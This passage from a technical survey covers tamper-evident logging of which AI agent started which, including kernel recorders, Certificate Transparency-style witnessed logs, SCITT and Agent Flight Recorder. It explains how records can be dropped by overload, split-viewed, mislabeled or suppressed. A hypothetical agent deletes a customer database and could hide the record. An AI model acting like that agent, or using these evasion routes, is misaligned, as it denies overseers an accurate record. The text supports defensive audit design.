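The wait averaged 5.9 milliseconds with a full one-megabyte buffer. The same transfer took 24 milliseconds with a write-once memory card and 128 with a write-once USB stick.

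The device confirms receipt before it has written the records to its drive, so it needs about a second of backup power. Without that, an intruder could destroy the newest records by cutting the power.

The other 33 calls that HardLog records mostly handle files and network connections. The kernel lets them go ahead and sends their records shortly afterwards. If *t* is the longest time needed to send a full buffer and *c* is a small fixed cost, the longest delay is

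delay = 2*t* + *c*.

The factor of two covers a record that arrives just after the kernel has begun sending a batch and has to wait for that batch and then its own. With a one-megabyte buffer, *t* is about 6 milliseconds, and the longest delay in 1,000 stress tests was under 15 milliseconds. To keep this limit under load, HardLog gives the sending thread the highest priority, shields it from most interrupts and reserves part of the processor's cache for it. If the buffer fills anyway, HardLog pauses the programs producing records.

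Deleting a file is one of the 33 calls. If D deletes the customer database, the record of D's start is already on the device, but the record of the deletion may stay in the kernel for a few milliseconds. D could suppress the deletion record only by taking over the kernel in that time without making a critical call.

The published list also omits clone3. A harness that used clone3 would leave no record of the copy, although the start of D's program would still produce one. The administrator sets the list and can easily add the call.

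Across eight programs, including a web browser, a web server and several databases, HardLog increased running time by a geometric mean of 6.3%. Linux's standard audit service, which doesn't protect its records, added 9.5%. HardLog slowed the Redis database by 48% and the memcached database by 10%, while the audit service slowed them by 64% and 50%. GNU Octave, a program for scientific computing, was slower with HardLog than with the audit service because it made 73 critical calls a second, while most of the other programs made fewer than 20. As with Houlihan and Du's scheme, the wait would matter mainly to agents that run thousands of short commands.

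### Who holds the device's key

HardLog's guarantee depends on the device's software, the administrator, and the kernel until an intruder takes it over. The prototype device ran Linux, but in *Hardlog*, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) suggest a small or formally verified operating system for a real product. They exclude physical attacks and treat every record made after a takeover as worthless. Microsoft has archived the prototype's code, so an operator who used it would have to maintain it.

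Like the seals, the design does little against the company itself, because the company's administrator can delete records and reset the index. The administrator also generates the device's private key, and anyone who kept a copy could impersonate the device and present an invented log. An outside auditor would have to set up the device, hold the administrator's key and check that nobody had unplugged or opened the device. Even then, the operator could run a kernel that never sent the device a record of D starting.

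### OmniLog: protected memory instead of a device

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, considered a 15-millisecond delay too long because a simple attack module on their machine needed only about 5 milliseconds to load and overwrite a known location in memory. They also compared 164 published kernel exploits with the rules that recorders use to choose which system calls to log. The academic rule set, which HardLog follows, had the best coverage but logged on average only 15.4% of the calls in an exploit.

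OmniLog records every system call and protects each record before the call proceeds. This is practical because it first copies records to memory instead of to a device. A small monitor, running with more privilege than the operating system, stops the kernel from accessing that memory and later writes the records to a drive that the kernel cannot use. The monitor also intercepts requests to switch off or restart the machine so it can save the records first. It relies on TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors, or on the virtualisation features of x86 processors.

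Average overhead was 3.2% on Arm and 3.6% on x86, compared with about 29% for Linux's audit service when it also logged every call. The trusted computing base now includes the processor's isolation features and the monitor. In the x86 prototype, the monitor was part of a full hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. On a rented machine, the cloud provider normally controls the hypervisor. Gandhi and colleagues say that the trusted execution environments on Intel and AMD processors would not remove the dependence on the provider, because the provider would still control storage and power.

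### Why recorders lose events

On most machines, the programs that produce events run on the same processor cores as the recorder that stores them. The kernel's scheduler chooses which program runs next, and general-purpose schedulers are designed to share time fairly, regardless of whether the recorder is falling behind. Records wait in a buffer until the recorder runs.

Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 records, the machine produces 300,000 a second and the storing program can handle 200,000 a second. The buffer fills after one second, and from then on the recorder loses a third of new records. If other programs take half of the storing program's processor time, the buffer fills in half a second and the loss rises to two thirds. A burst of activity therefore increases losses both by creating more records and by leaving less processor time to store them.

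Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied this weakness across existing recorders and called it the "super producer" threat, after a program that produces events faster than the recorder can store them. Jiang (2023) concluded in the conference slides that an attacker could use such a program to disable existing recorders or paralyse the whole machine. The outcome presumably depends on whether the recorder drops records or makes programs wait.

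In *No Provenance Left Behind* (EuroSys, April 2027), Mao, Ujcich and Ma copied a confidential folder to another machine while a separate program overloaded the recorder. The recorder lost nearly all the records from that period, and the copying did not appear in the graph reconstructed from the remaining records. The program needed no special rights or knowledge of the recorder to do this.

### NoDrop: each thread stores its own events

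Jiang and colleagues' remedy, NoDrop, removes the competition between the threads that produce events and the code that stores them. When a thread's buffer fills, NoDrop makes that thread run the storing code before it can continue. A thread that produces many events therefore uses its own processor time to store them, so a burst from C does not stop the recorder from storing "B started D". On eight hardware configurations, NoDrop slowed applications by 6.30% less on average than Sysdig, a widely used open-source recorder.

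Running the recorder's storing code inside the monitored process creates a new risk, because D's code runs there too. NoDrop separates the two with Memory Protection Keys, a feature of some Intel processors that can block access to parts of a process's memory. The guarantee therefore depends on that feature as well as on the kernel.

Mao and colleagues, who built a rival system, write that NoDrop works only on the old Linux 4.15 kernel, so they left it out of their tests. On current kernels, they say, it would have to pause at a point where the kernel does not allow it, which can freeze or crash the machine. An operator who wants to use NoDrop today faces the same maintenance problem that ended LPM.

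### Venus: slowing the producers

Mao and colleagues changed the scheduler instead. Their system, Venus, sorts running tasks into four queues. Three of them have a waiting time, which must pass before the scheduler can take another task from the same queue. A task that threatens to flood the recorder goes into a queue with a long wait, which limits how fast it can produce events. The program that stores the records stays in the fourth queue, which has no waiting time.

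A small neural network chooses the queue. Its 11 inputs describe the task's recent behaviour and the recorder's state, including how many of the task's events the recorder dropped and how much buffer space is free. In training, the network received a penalty equal to the share of events lost in the next round and a smaller reward for keeping the processor busy. Without that reward, it could have learned to prevent losses by holding everything back. Training took 81 minutes on average, and each recorder needs its own network.

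The team tested Venus on eight benchmarks with two recorders, Sysdig and eAudit, and compared it with Linux's default scheduler and two others, LAVD and Rusty. The table shows the share of events lost in the tests where at least one scheduler lost events.

| Test | Linux default | LAVD | Rusty | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many processes scanning a directory, Sysdig | 39.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
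| Many processes scanning a directory, eAudit | 0% | 15.1% | about 15% | 0% |
| Web server under load, Sysdig | 5.9% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 0% |

The paper's headline result, that Venus prevented loss where other schedulers lost 39% to 98% of events, applies to the first row. No scheduler lost any events in the six lighter benchmarks.

Mao and colleagues say that Venus gives no formal guarantee of completeness. In their experiments, a version of the network that received only the inputs about tasks prevented losses during training, with 50 processes scanning a directory, but lost 55% of events in a test with 288. The full version passed that test, but its training had included a lighter form of the test, so it might fail on a load that differs more from its training.

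Learning also contributes less than the queues. Venus still lost no records when it kept the queues but replaced the network with a simple rule, which was based on each task's rate of system calls and tuned on the test programs. The network improved speed over the rule by about 12% on average with Sysdig and under 1% with eAudit.

Venus slows programs that exchange many short messages. A message and reply between two processes took up to 20 times as long as under the default scheduler, but still less than 0.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds an agent may wait for a model. A more serious limitation for spawn records is that Venus treats all events as equally important. In training, the network was penalized no more for losing "B started D" than for losing one of a million file reads. Mao and colleagues suggest giving events different weights but have not tried it.

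Venus also treats the recorder and the scheduler as trusted. It relies on other systems to protect stored logs, so an operator would need to combine it with something like HardLog or a seal.

### A gap or an absence

Most agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so a handful of them would rarely overload a recorder, but the commands they run can. If A starts several hundred short-lived agents at once, each start opens program files and libraries, and each agent may then search a code base or run tests. Of the eight benchmarks in the table, the directory test is the closest to this case because it also starts many processes at the same time. The records of which agent started which arrive during the burst, when the recorder is most likely to drop them, so D could be missing from the log even if nobody removed its record.

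An auditor can learn more if the recorder numbers each event as it happens, before the record enters a buffer that might drop it. Suppose the log of A, B, C and D reaches the auditor in one of these forms:

| Numbered lines in the log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1: A started B. 2: A started C. 4: D deleted the database. | The recorder saw a third event, and its record is missing. |
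| 1: A started B. 2: A started C. 3: D deleted the database. | The recorder did not number any event for the start of D. |
| 1: A started B. 2: A started C. | The log may be complete, or someone may have cut off the end. |

The first log has a gap in its numbering. The missing record is probably the start of D, since D acts in line 4 and no record shows where it came from, but the gap alone does not prove this. The second log has no gap, but the start of D is still missing. D may have started inside a harness process or on another machine, where this recorder could not detect it, or someone may have set the recorder to ignore it. The third log would need a closing record, or a regular one every few seconds, to show where it should end.

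A gap in the numbering reveals a dropped record only if records are numbered before they can be dropped. HardLog's index counts records as the device stores them, so it would have no gap even if the kernel had dropped a record on the way. HardLog avoids this by pausing programs instead of dropping records. The numbers also need the same protection as the records, since anyone who can rewrite the log can renumber it. If each processor core has its own buffer, each core also needs its own sequence.

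A loss counter is simpler. The recorder counts the records it drops and writes the total to the log when it has room again. The auditor learns how many records are missing from a period, but not what they contained. Separate counts for each process would help more. Venus already tracks how many of each task's events the recorder dropped, but only as an input to its network. If the log showed that the recorder had lost one record from B and none from C, the auditor would have reason to suspect that B started D.

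Neither method shows why a record is missing. An intruder can overload the recorder deliberately, and an operator can do the same and call it an accident. An auditor could test that claim by running a similar load on the same kind of machine. The test has to use the same recorder, because recorders differ widely in how many events they lose. In the directory test under Linux's default scheduler, Sysdig lost 39% of events and eAudit lost none.

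### Stopping the machine or recording the loss

When a recorder cannot keep up, it can make programs wait, or let them continue and note what it missed. In 2015 a developer complained on a mailing list that Linux's audit system slowed and sometimes froze his machine when his program could not read records fast enough. Steve Grubb (2015), who maintained the audit tools, replied in *Auditd framework slowdowns (sometimes freezes) the entire system* that this was "by design". He wrote that people who rely on auditing would normally rather have access denied than lose track of who was using what.

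HardLog follows the same principle. When the device's drive is nearly full, the kernel pauses every program that makes a recorded call until the administrator frees space. OmniLog halts the machine when its log drive fills up, and LPM was meant to refuse any operation it could not record. Under such a policy, D's absence from the log is strong evidence that the recorder did not cover D's start or that someone interfered.

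The pauses let a misbehaving agent stop everyone else's work by producing events. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might abuse them and suggest limiting how many recorded events a program may cause per second, but leave this to future work. An operator whose machines control something that must not stop will usually prefer to keep running and record that events were lost.

Agents start other agents far less often than they read files, and an agent can easily wait a few milliseconds for its helper. An operator could therefore refuse to start D until protected storage had confirmed the record "B started D", and only count any file reads that the recorder dropped. HardLog's critical list is close to this, although HardLog pauses programs for both kinds of record when its buffer is full. The storage need not be a special device. Ahmad and colleagues ruled out remote storage partly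 because employees' home connections are slow, which is not a problem in a data centre. A harness could also wait for confirmation before starting agents that share its process.

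## Certificate Transparency and its successors: logs that outsiders can check

The recorders described so far protect a log from intruders but leave it under the control of the company that runs the machines. Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of website certificates, also guards against tampering by the log's own operator. Anyone can download a CT log and check whether its operator has changed or removed an entry.

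### Why browsers want certificates in public logs

A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to a public key, and a browser uses it to check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser generally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. An authority could therefore give someone a certificate for a site they don't own, by mistake or because an intruder controlled it, and the site's owner might never find out. According to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*, work on the logs began in 2011, after attackers compromised the authority DigiNotar and it began issuing malicious certificates. Google engineers submitted a draft standard the next year.

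An authority now issues a certificate in roughly these steps:

1. The authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain and prepares a precertificate, which contains the same information as the final certificate.
2. It sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate.
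4. When someone visits the site, the browser refuses the certificate if it lacks enough SCTs from logs the browser recognises.
5. Programs called monitors download the logs and alert site owners to certificates they didn't ask for.

Google's *Certificate Transparency* slides list three obligations: authorities must submit certificates to the logs, browsers must refuse certificates that are not in a trusted log, and verifiers must inspect the logs' contents. The logs are nearly complete because browsers' refusal makes an unlogged certificate of little use. Site owners can spot false entries because they know which certificates they requested. Andrew Ayer, who runs one of the services that monitor the logs, credits the system with getting several untrustworthy authorities removed from browsers' lists (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021).

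### A tree of eight records

A hash chain is a poor structure for a log that many outsiders want to check, because proving that one record is in it means handing over a large part of the chain. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 kilobytes in their prototype.

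A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. It was already a well-known way to check data from a trusted author when Crosby and Wallach applied it to a log whose keeper nobody trusts. They showed how the keeper can prove that two snapshots of the log have the same history up to the earlier one.

Suppose the log of A, B, C and D grows to eight records. The first four are the same as before: A started B (code 12), A started C (13), B started D (24), and D deleted the customer database (40). Then C started E (35), C started F (36), F started G (67) and G started H (78). The toy function from the first section hashes each code separately. To join two hashes, it multiplies the left one by 1,000 and adds the right one, then squares and divides as before.

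```
                           767
                     /             \
             775                         624
          /       \                   /       \
      287           908           196           774
     /   \         /   \         /   \         /   \
   144    169    576    603    228    299    501    102
    1      2      3      4      5      6      7      8
```

The keeper signs the number of records and the root, here 8 and 767. This signed statement is called a signed tree head in CT and a checkpoint in newer systems.

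To prove that the third record, "B started D", is in the log, the keeper hands over the record and the hashes 603, 287 and 624. The checker hashes the record and gets 576. Joining 576 and 603 gives 908, joining 287 and 908 gives 775, and joining 775 and 624 gives 767, which matches the signed root. The checker can verify this inclusion proof without seeing the other seven records. If the keeper offers "C started D" (34) with the same three hashes, the result is 890, which doesn't match the root, so the proof fails.

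A consistency proof shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Suppose the keeper also signed a root when the log had only three records, and that root was 182, the result of joining 287 and 576. The keeper hands over 287, 576, 603 and 624. The checker joins the first two to get 182, the old root, then uses all four to calculate 767, the new root. Because 287 and 576 go into both results, the first three records must be the same in both trees. If the keeper had changed the third record in the meantime, it would need hashes that lead to both signed roots, and with a real hash function it could not find them.

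An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof contains 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof for the same log is about as short.

On one processor core, the 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second when it signed a new root for every event, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Most current logs avoid this slowdown by adding records in batches and signing once per batch.

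The mathematics exposes tampering only if somebody uses it to check the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and that whoever submits a record behaves correctly while submitting it, although that party may later help the keeper to tamper. A keeper that knows nobody will check a particular record can change that record without being caught.

### Two trees for two audiences

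Both proofs depend on a root that the checker already holds, so a keeper can cheat by signing two different roots. An operator might show a regulator the tree with root 767 and show a customer a tree with root 890, in which C started D. In this situation, called a split view, each would receive valid proofs and see a log that only grew. The regulator and the customer could detect the problem by comparing roots, since two different signed roots for a log of eight records are enough to prove that something is wrong, but they may not know about each other.

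Witnesses make sure everyone sees the same log. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest root it has signed for each log. When the log's keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. It has to store just one root per log, so it costs little to run. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* notes that witnesses do not look at the records themselves. Monitors have to judge whether the log's contents are right.

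Users and monitors then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Suppose there are *N* witnesses, users require *k* signatures and monitors require *m*. If the keeper shows one root to users and a conflicting one to monitors, at least *k* + *m* − *N* witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never does that. A split view is therefore impossible if

honest witnesses ≥ 2*N* − *k* − *m* + 1,

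provided that *k* + *m* is greater than *N*.

| Witnesses | Signatures users require | Signatures monitors require | Honest witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 are not enough |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under the two-of-three rule in the first row, one dishonest witness can sign both roots while each of the two honest witnesses sees only one. The rule therefore works if one witness is offline, but not if one is dishonest.

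In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda applies this two-of-three rule to a small public directory of encryption keys. He writes that users are protected unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. By the count above, that holds only if monitors require every witness's signature. He notes that under a three-of-ten rule for users, the keeper must show monitors at least eight signatures. His company, Geomys, runs the directory and owns one of the three witnesses in his default list, so if monitors accept two signatures, Geomys could in principle split the view alone. That matters little for a demonstration, but an investigator should not accept the same arrangement from an AI company.

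A keeper can also hide a new record by showing monitors an old root. Witnesses timestamp their signatures, so a monitor that checks the time will notice that the root is old.

There are still few independent witnesses. Transparency.dev counted 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers held by custodians around the world, but treated them as a single "reputational unit". TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, so a rule requiring eight of the 15 would protect against broken or stolen devices but would still mean trusting TrustFabric.

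### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries, and the root it calculated from them did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer reported the mismatch to the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss CT. Google's monitoring had also detected it.

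Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert replied that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the root. Ayer tested this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and found one of the altered hashes in the tree.

DigiCert could not repair the log. Making the entry match would have required finding a certificate that hashes to the wrong value, which is infeasible. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have created two conflicting roots, which is what a dishonest keeper would produce. Andrew Ayer pointed out on the list that checkers could no longer audit the SCT for that entry, because they would look for the correct hash and not find it.

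O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. He stressed that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert and that hardware errors or cosmic rays can flip a bit. Existing certificates kept working because Chrome and Apple required each one to have SCTs from two to five logs, depending on how long it was valid, and only one of those logs still had to be in good standing. According to Ayer, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without affecting web users. DeBlasio (2022) reported in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome retired more of DigiCert's Yeti logs in October 2022, this time because of database failures.

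The tree showed that the signed root and the entries disagreed, but not why. Other evidence suggests an accident. Only one of the hash's 256 bits was different, whereas replacing one certificate with another would have changed about half of them. No certificate could match the altered hash, so the error did not help anyone pass off a false one. This is persuasive, but someone who wanted to make a single entry unverifiable could flip one bit on purpose and blame the hardware.

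Chrome did not have to decide whether the wrong root was an accident, because it retires any log that has signed one, whatever the reason, and other logs hold copies of the same certificates. If the operator of a spawn log keeps the only copy, and the hash of "B started D" has one wrong bit, an investigator needs to know whether the operator's explanation is true, which cannot be checked from the hashes. Registering the same records in two independent logs would help, since an accident is unlikely to corrupt the same record in both.

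In 2020 someone also compromised a CT log's private key, which would have let them forge SCTs for certificates that the log had never contained. Browsers still retired the log in the ordinary way and continued to count its old SCTs towards the required number. An SCT is only a signed promise, so a thief with the key can make one without touching the log. An inclusion proof is harder to fake, because the thief would also have to create a false root and get witnesses to sign it.

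### SCITT, Rekor and timestamps

CT accepts only certificates from recognised authorities because, as Ayer explains, a log open to anyone's certificates would fill up with spam. Engineers have since built more general versions of CT.

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a design called SCITT, mainly for statements about software, such as test results or lists of components. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.

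The receipt consists of an inclusion proof and the service's signature. In the standard's worked example, the statement is the last of eight records in the log, and the receipt contains three hashes, as in the drawing above. Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt without contacting the service. A valid receipt proves that the service registered this statement from this issuer.

Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", so the statement may still be false. They also write that issuers can register some of their statements and leave out the rest. The order in the log may differ from the order in which issuers made their statements, so a spawn record could appear after the deletion it explains. The standard also allows a service whose key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft. That is reasonable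 for a service that several companies use. If the operator ran the service itself, it could falsely claim a theft to remove the last few hours of records, and only people who had kept receipts or witnessed roots could object.

SCITT requires that everyone see the same log but leaves the method to each service's data structure, so a customer has to ask whether independent witnesses sign the log's roots. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the interface for programs that talk to such services, was still a draft in May 2026.

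Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign their software. Each entry links a signature to the hash of what was signed. Sigstore released a redesigned version in October 2025, which it announced in *Rekor v2 GA*. Rekor now returns an inclusion proof when a developer uploads an entry, which takes a few seconds because the log collects entries into batches. Sigstore plans to start new logs periodically and freeze the old ones to keep each log to a manageable size.

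The announcement promised witnessing "soon", and the Sigstore code released the following month enabled it. NVIDIA's user guide, *Rekor v2 Signing*, lists witnessing among the log's properties. In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* described work on a monitoring tool that notifies developers when a new entry appears under their name. Developers who did not make the release learn that someone else did, much as a site owner learns of a false certificate.

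The old Rekor also returned a signed timestamp with each entry. The new one relies on a timestamp authority for this, a separate service that signs a hash together with the current time. The timestamp shows that data with that hash existed at that time, as long as the authority's clock was right and nobody has stolen its key. The authority receives only the hash, so the contents can stay secret.

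A timestamp is weaker than a log entry in one way, because the timestamping authority need not publish a list of what it has signed. An operator could have "B started D" and "C started D" stamped in the same minute, keep both stamps, and later produce whichever version suited it. In a public log, others could find the second entry, but they would have to look for it, because an inclusion proof for one record does not show that no other record contradicts it. Valsorda describes the same limitation in his directory, where a proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the latest one for that person.

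### A digest of the spawn log every minute

Suppose the operator of A, B, C and D keeps its spawn records in a Merkle tree and registers the root in a public, witnessed log at the end of each minute. A day's roots come to only 1,440 hashes, or about 46 kilobytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes anchoring them on a blockchain, which would serve the same purpose.

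If B starts D at 14:03:20, the operator has 40 seconds to change the record. After that, any outsider can detect a change to "C started D", even if the operator owns every machine and key in the building.

An outsider cannot tell from the root whether the harness left out the start of D or recorded the wrong parent for D from the beginning, just as with the outsider's copy of a hash chain in the first section. Crosby and Wallach's assumption about submitters fails here because the harness, which submits the records, belongs to the same company as the log.

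CT closes this gap with outsiders who can compare records or, like browsers, refuse unlogged certificates. The nearest equivalent for agents would be an outside service that rejects requests from any agent without a receipt for its spawn record. For example, if another company owned the customer database, it could demand a receipt from D before granting access. Birkholz and colleagues give similar advice to anyone who relies on SCITT statements. This check would reveal that D's spawn record was missing only if D needed something from an outsider, so it would not help if D deleted a database on the operator's own machines.

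Nobody outside has independent knowledge of who D's parent was either, as a site owner would for a certificate, unless the task crosses company boundaries. If B belongs to one company and asks another company's service to start D, each company has its own account of the request, and the two logs can be compared.

Publishing a digest also does not preserve the record behind it. An operator under investigation can produce the public root and say that the disk holding the records has failed. Valsorda notes the same problem with his directory, where losing an original key would look exactly like refusing to show a malicious one. Requiring the operator to deposit an encrypted copy of the records with someone else each time it published a root would help an investigator.

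Operators have good reasons not to publish the records themselves. The instructions that B gives D may contain customer names, passwords or business plans, which would stay in a public log permanently. Operators can publish hashes instead, as the SCITT standard allows, but a hash hides a record only if people cannot guess it. A company with 1,000 named agents has about a million possible records of the form "X started Y", and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. Even if the operator publishes only the root, an inclusion proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring record. In the tree above, whoever receives the proof for "B started D" also receives 603, and could hash likely records until one matched.

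The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only to someone entitled to read the record. The operator must then keep the random numbers as carefully as the records, since without them it cannot prove what the hashes stood for.

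## Agent Flight Recorder and other recorders built for AI agents

A public log can prove that nobody has changed the record "B started D" since the operator registered it, but a component on the operator's side, usually the harness, has to write that record first. Several other components also handle the start of D, and each could keep its own record.

### From B's request to a running agent

B starts D when B's model generates a tool call, a structured text request that names an operation (here, "start an agent") and describes the new agent's task. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can log the request before sending it. The kernel on the harness's machine receives it as encrypted network traffic, so a recorder in the kernel can log that data arrived but not that it contained a request for a new agent.

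The harness reads the request and may accept it, refuse it or change the task. If it accepts, it gives D an identifier and builds D's context. Normally only the harness has access to which agent made the request, which agent resulted and whether the start succeeded, so its record is the most informative. But a faulty or compromised harness can write C's name instead of B's, or write nothing, and the kernel would log at most that the harness wrote to a file.

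Some operators put a tool gateway, a separate program that checks each call and passes it on, between the agents and their tools. If the gateway runs on another machine, D can't edit the gateway's log from the harness's machine. The gateway may still rely on the harness to identify which agent made a call, and then a wrong label from the harness puts the same error in both logs.

What the kernel can record depends on how the harness starts D:

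- **As a new process.** The kernel records the start. If B and C are conversations inside one harness process, however, it records the harness as D's parent, whichever of them asked.
- **In a container**, a package that isolates a program from others on the machine. The harness usually asks a background service to start it, so the kernel records that service as the parent. If the service chooses another machine, the first machine's kernel records only a network connection.
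- **As a call to a remote model service.** The harness sends D's context to the provider, often over a connection that is already open. No process starts, and the kernel cannot tell D's first request from B's next one.

In the last case, the provider receives D's whole context, but that context may not name B as the parent. The provider could try to match the task in B's tool call to the same words in D's first input a moment later. This would fail if B and C asked for the same task at about the same time, or if the harness reworded the task.

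| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could omit or falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own statement that B started D | Whatever the model gets wrong or leaves out | The model, or anyone whose text reaches its context |
| Harness or tool gateway | The request, both agents' identifiers and the result | Agents started outside it, such as from a command line | The operator, an intruder, or an agent that can write to its files |
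| Kernel | A new process and its parent process | Agents that share a process, and which agent asked a shared harness | The operator, or an intruder who gets past the recorder's defences |
| Model provider | The text that went to and from each agent's model | Commands run on the operator's machines, and models run elsewhere | The provider, or an operator who uses a second account or another provider |

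An investigator can compare two of these records. If the provider handled four separate conversations and the harness's log lists three agents, the log is probably missing one. The provider's copy is especially useful because the operator cannot edit it, but an AI company that runs agents on its own models is both operator and provider.

Records from different tools are also hard to join. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It finds that calls are scattered across the tools' logs, and that a call carries no checkable reference to the approval that justified it.

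### Signed traces with wrong links

A match that the provider makes from similar wording is a link inferred after the event. Wang and colleagues point out in their June 2026 survey that protecting a trace from changes does not make its inferred links correct. If an analysis tool infers from the wording that C started D, and the operator signs the resulting graph, the signature can show that nobody has altered the graph since, but the link may still be wrong. A signed record should therefore mark which links the harness recorded and which someone added later.

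Most agent traces seem to lack even the signature. The survey found that published descriptions of agent tracing systems do not establish that the traces are tamper-evident or attested. The team did not inspect the software, so a system may have protections that its paper does not mention. Wang and colleagues consider an unprotected log adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read the trace, but not for an audit.

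Wang and colleagues cite several unrefereed papers that argue for something better, including *Audit trails for accountability in large language models* by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026). They treat it as a case for building audit-trail infrastructure, not as evidence that existing systems have it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator might sign only a trace's structure, meaning its nodes, links and order. This would suit spawn records, because the structure shows which agent started which, and the operator would not have to reveal what the agents were working on.

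### What Agent Flight Recorder writes down

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, for disputes in which the operator might want to rewrite its own logs. In one case they want it to settle, which is much like D's, a coding agent deletes a production database, and the operator has to establish which command ran, which safety check approved it and whether a person agreed.

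The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. For D's deletion, they might contain the following.

| Field | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The call that D's model proposed, with its arguments |
| Policy evaluation | The rule that checked the call, its verdict and the policy version |
| Human approval | Who approved the call, what they were shown and when |
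| Execution | The exact command that went to the database |
| Effects | What the database returned |
| Context provenance | Hashes of documents D had read, and whether this was the test or live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | B's identity, the hash of B's event requesting D, and the authority B passed on |

The last field links D to B. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may be private, and the provider may forbid customers to log it. An investigator can therefore learn what D did but not the reasons it gave.

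Before hashing an event, the recorder converts it to a standard sequence of bytes, so that two programs that write the event's fields in a different order still get the same hash. The log holds only a short record of each event, including its number, time, tool name and the hash of its contents. The recorder can encrypt the contents and store them separately, with a different key for each event. The operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. However, the operator keeps the master secret, so an auditor needs the operator's cooperation, or a court order, to read any of the encrypted contents.

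### Chaining the records and anchoring them on a blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder links its records in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, batches of 100 in most of the tests. Each epoch gets a Merkle root *M*. The recorder then computes an epoch root *R*, which also depends on the epoch before:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

The eight records in the previous section's tree can form two epochs of four, with Merkle roots 775 and 624. With the same toy function and a starting value of zero, the epoch roots are 888 and 520. If the operator changes the third record to "C started D", the first Merkle root becomes 229 and the epoch roots become 388 and 966. Deleting a whole epoch also breaks the chain, because the next epoch root depends on it.

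The recorder publishes each epoch root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. It does not publish the events themselves. A small program on the blockchain stores the root, a pointer to the previous root, the time, and the sender's account address. Once the ledger holds 888 and 520, the altered log no longer matches it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing directly on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events in epochs of 100, compared with $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They based these figures on assumed prices and the computation they measured for each transaction on a test network. Smaller epochs cost more but leave less time to change a record before its root is public. At one event a second, an epoch of 100 takes 100 seconds to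 fill, while an epoch of 10 takes 10 seconds and raises the layer-2 cost to $22.95.

Real agents produce events at an uneven rate. If B starts D and both then wait an hour for a slow job, the epoch containing "B started D" may stay open for that hour. To protect spawn records sooner, an operator could close an epoch whenever one agent starts another, which would take one extra transaction each time.

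### Tests on artificial events

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python on simulated agent tool calls. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. When an epoch closed, preparing and signing the blockchain transaction took up to about 30 milliseconds, which would be negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

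The tampering tests attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the change. Each version adds a layer to the one before.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle roots added | Blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
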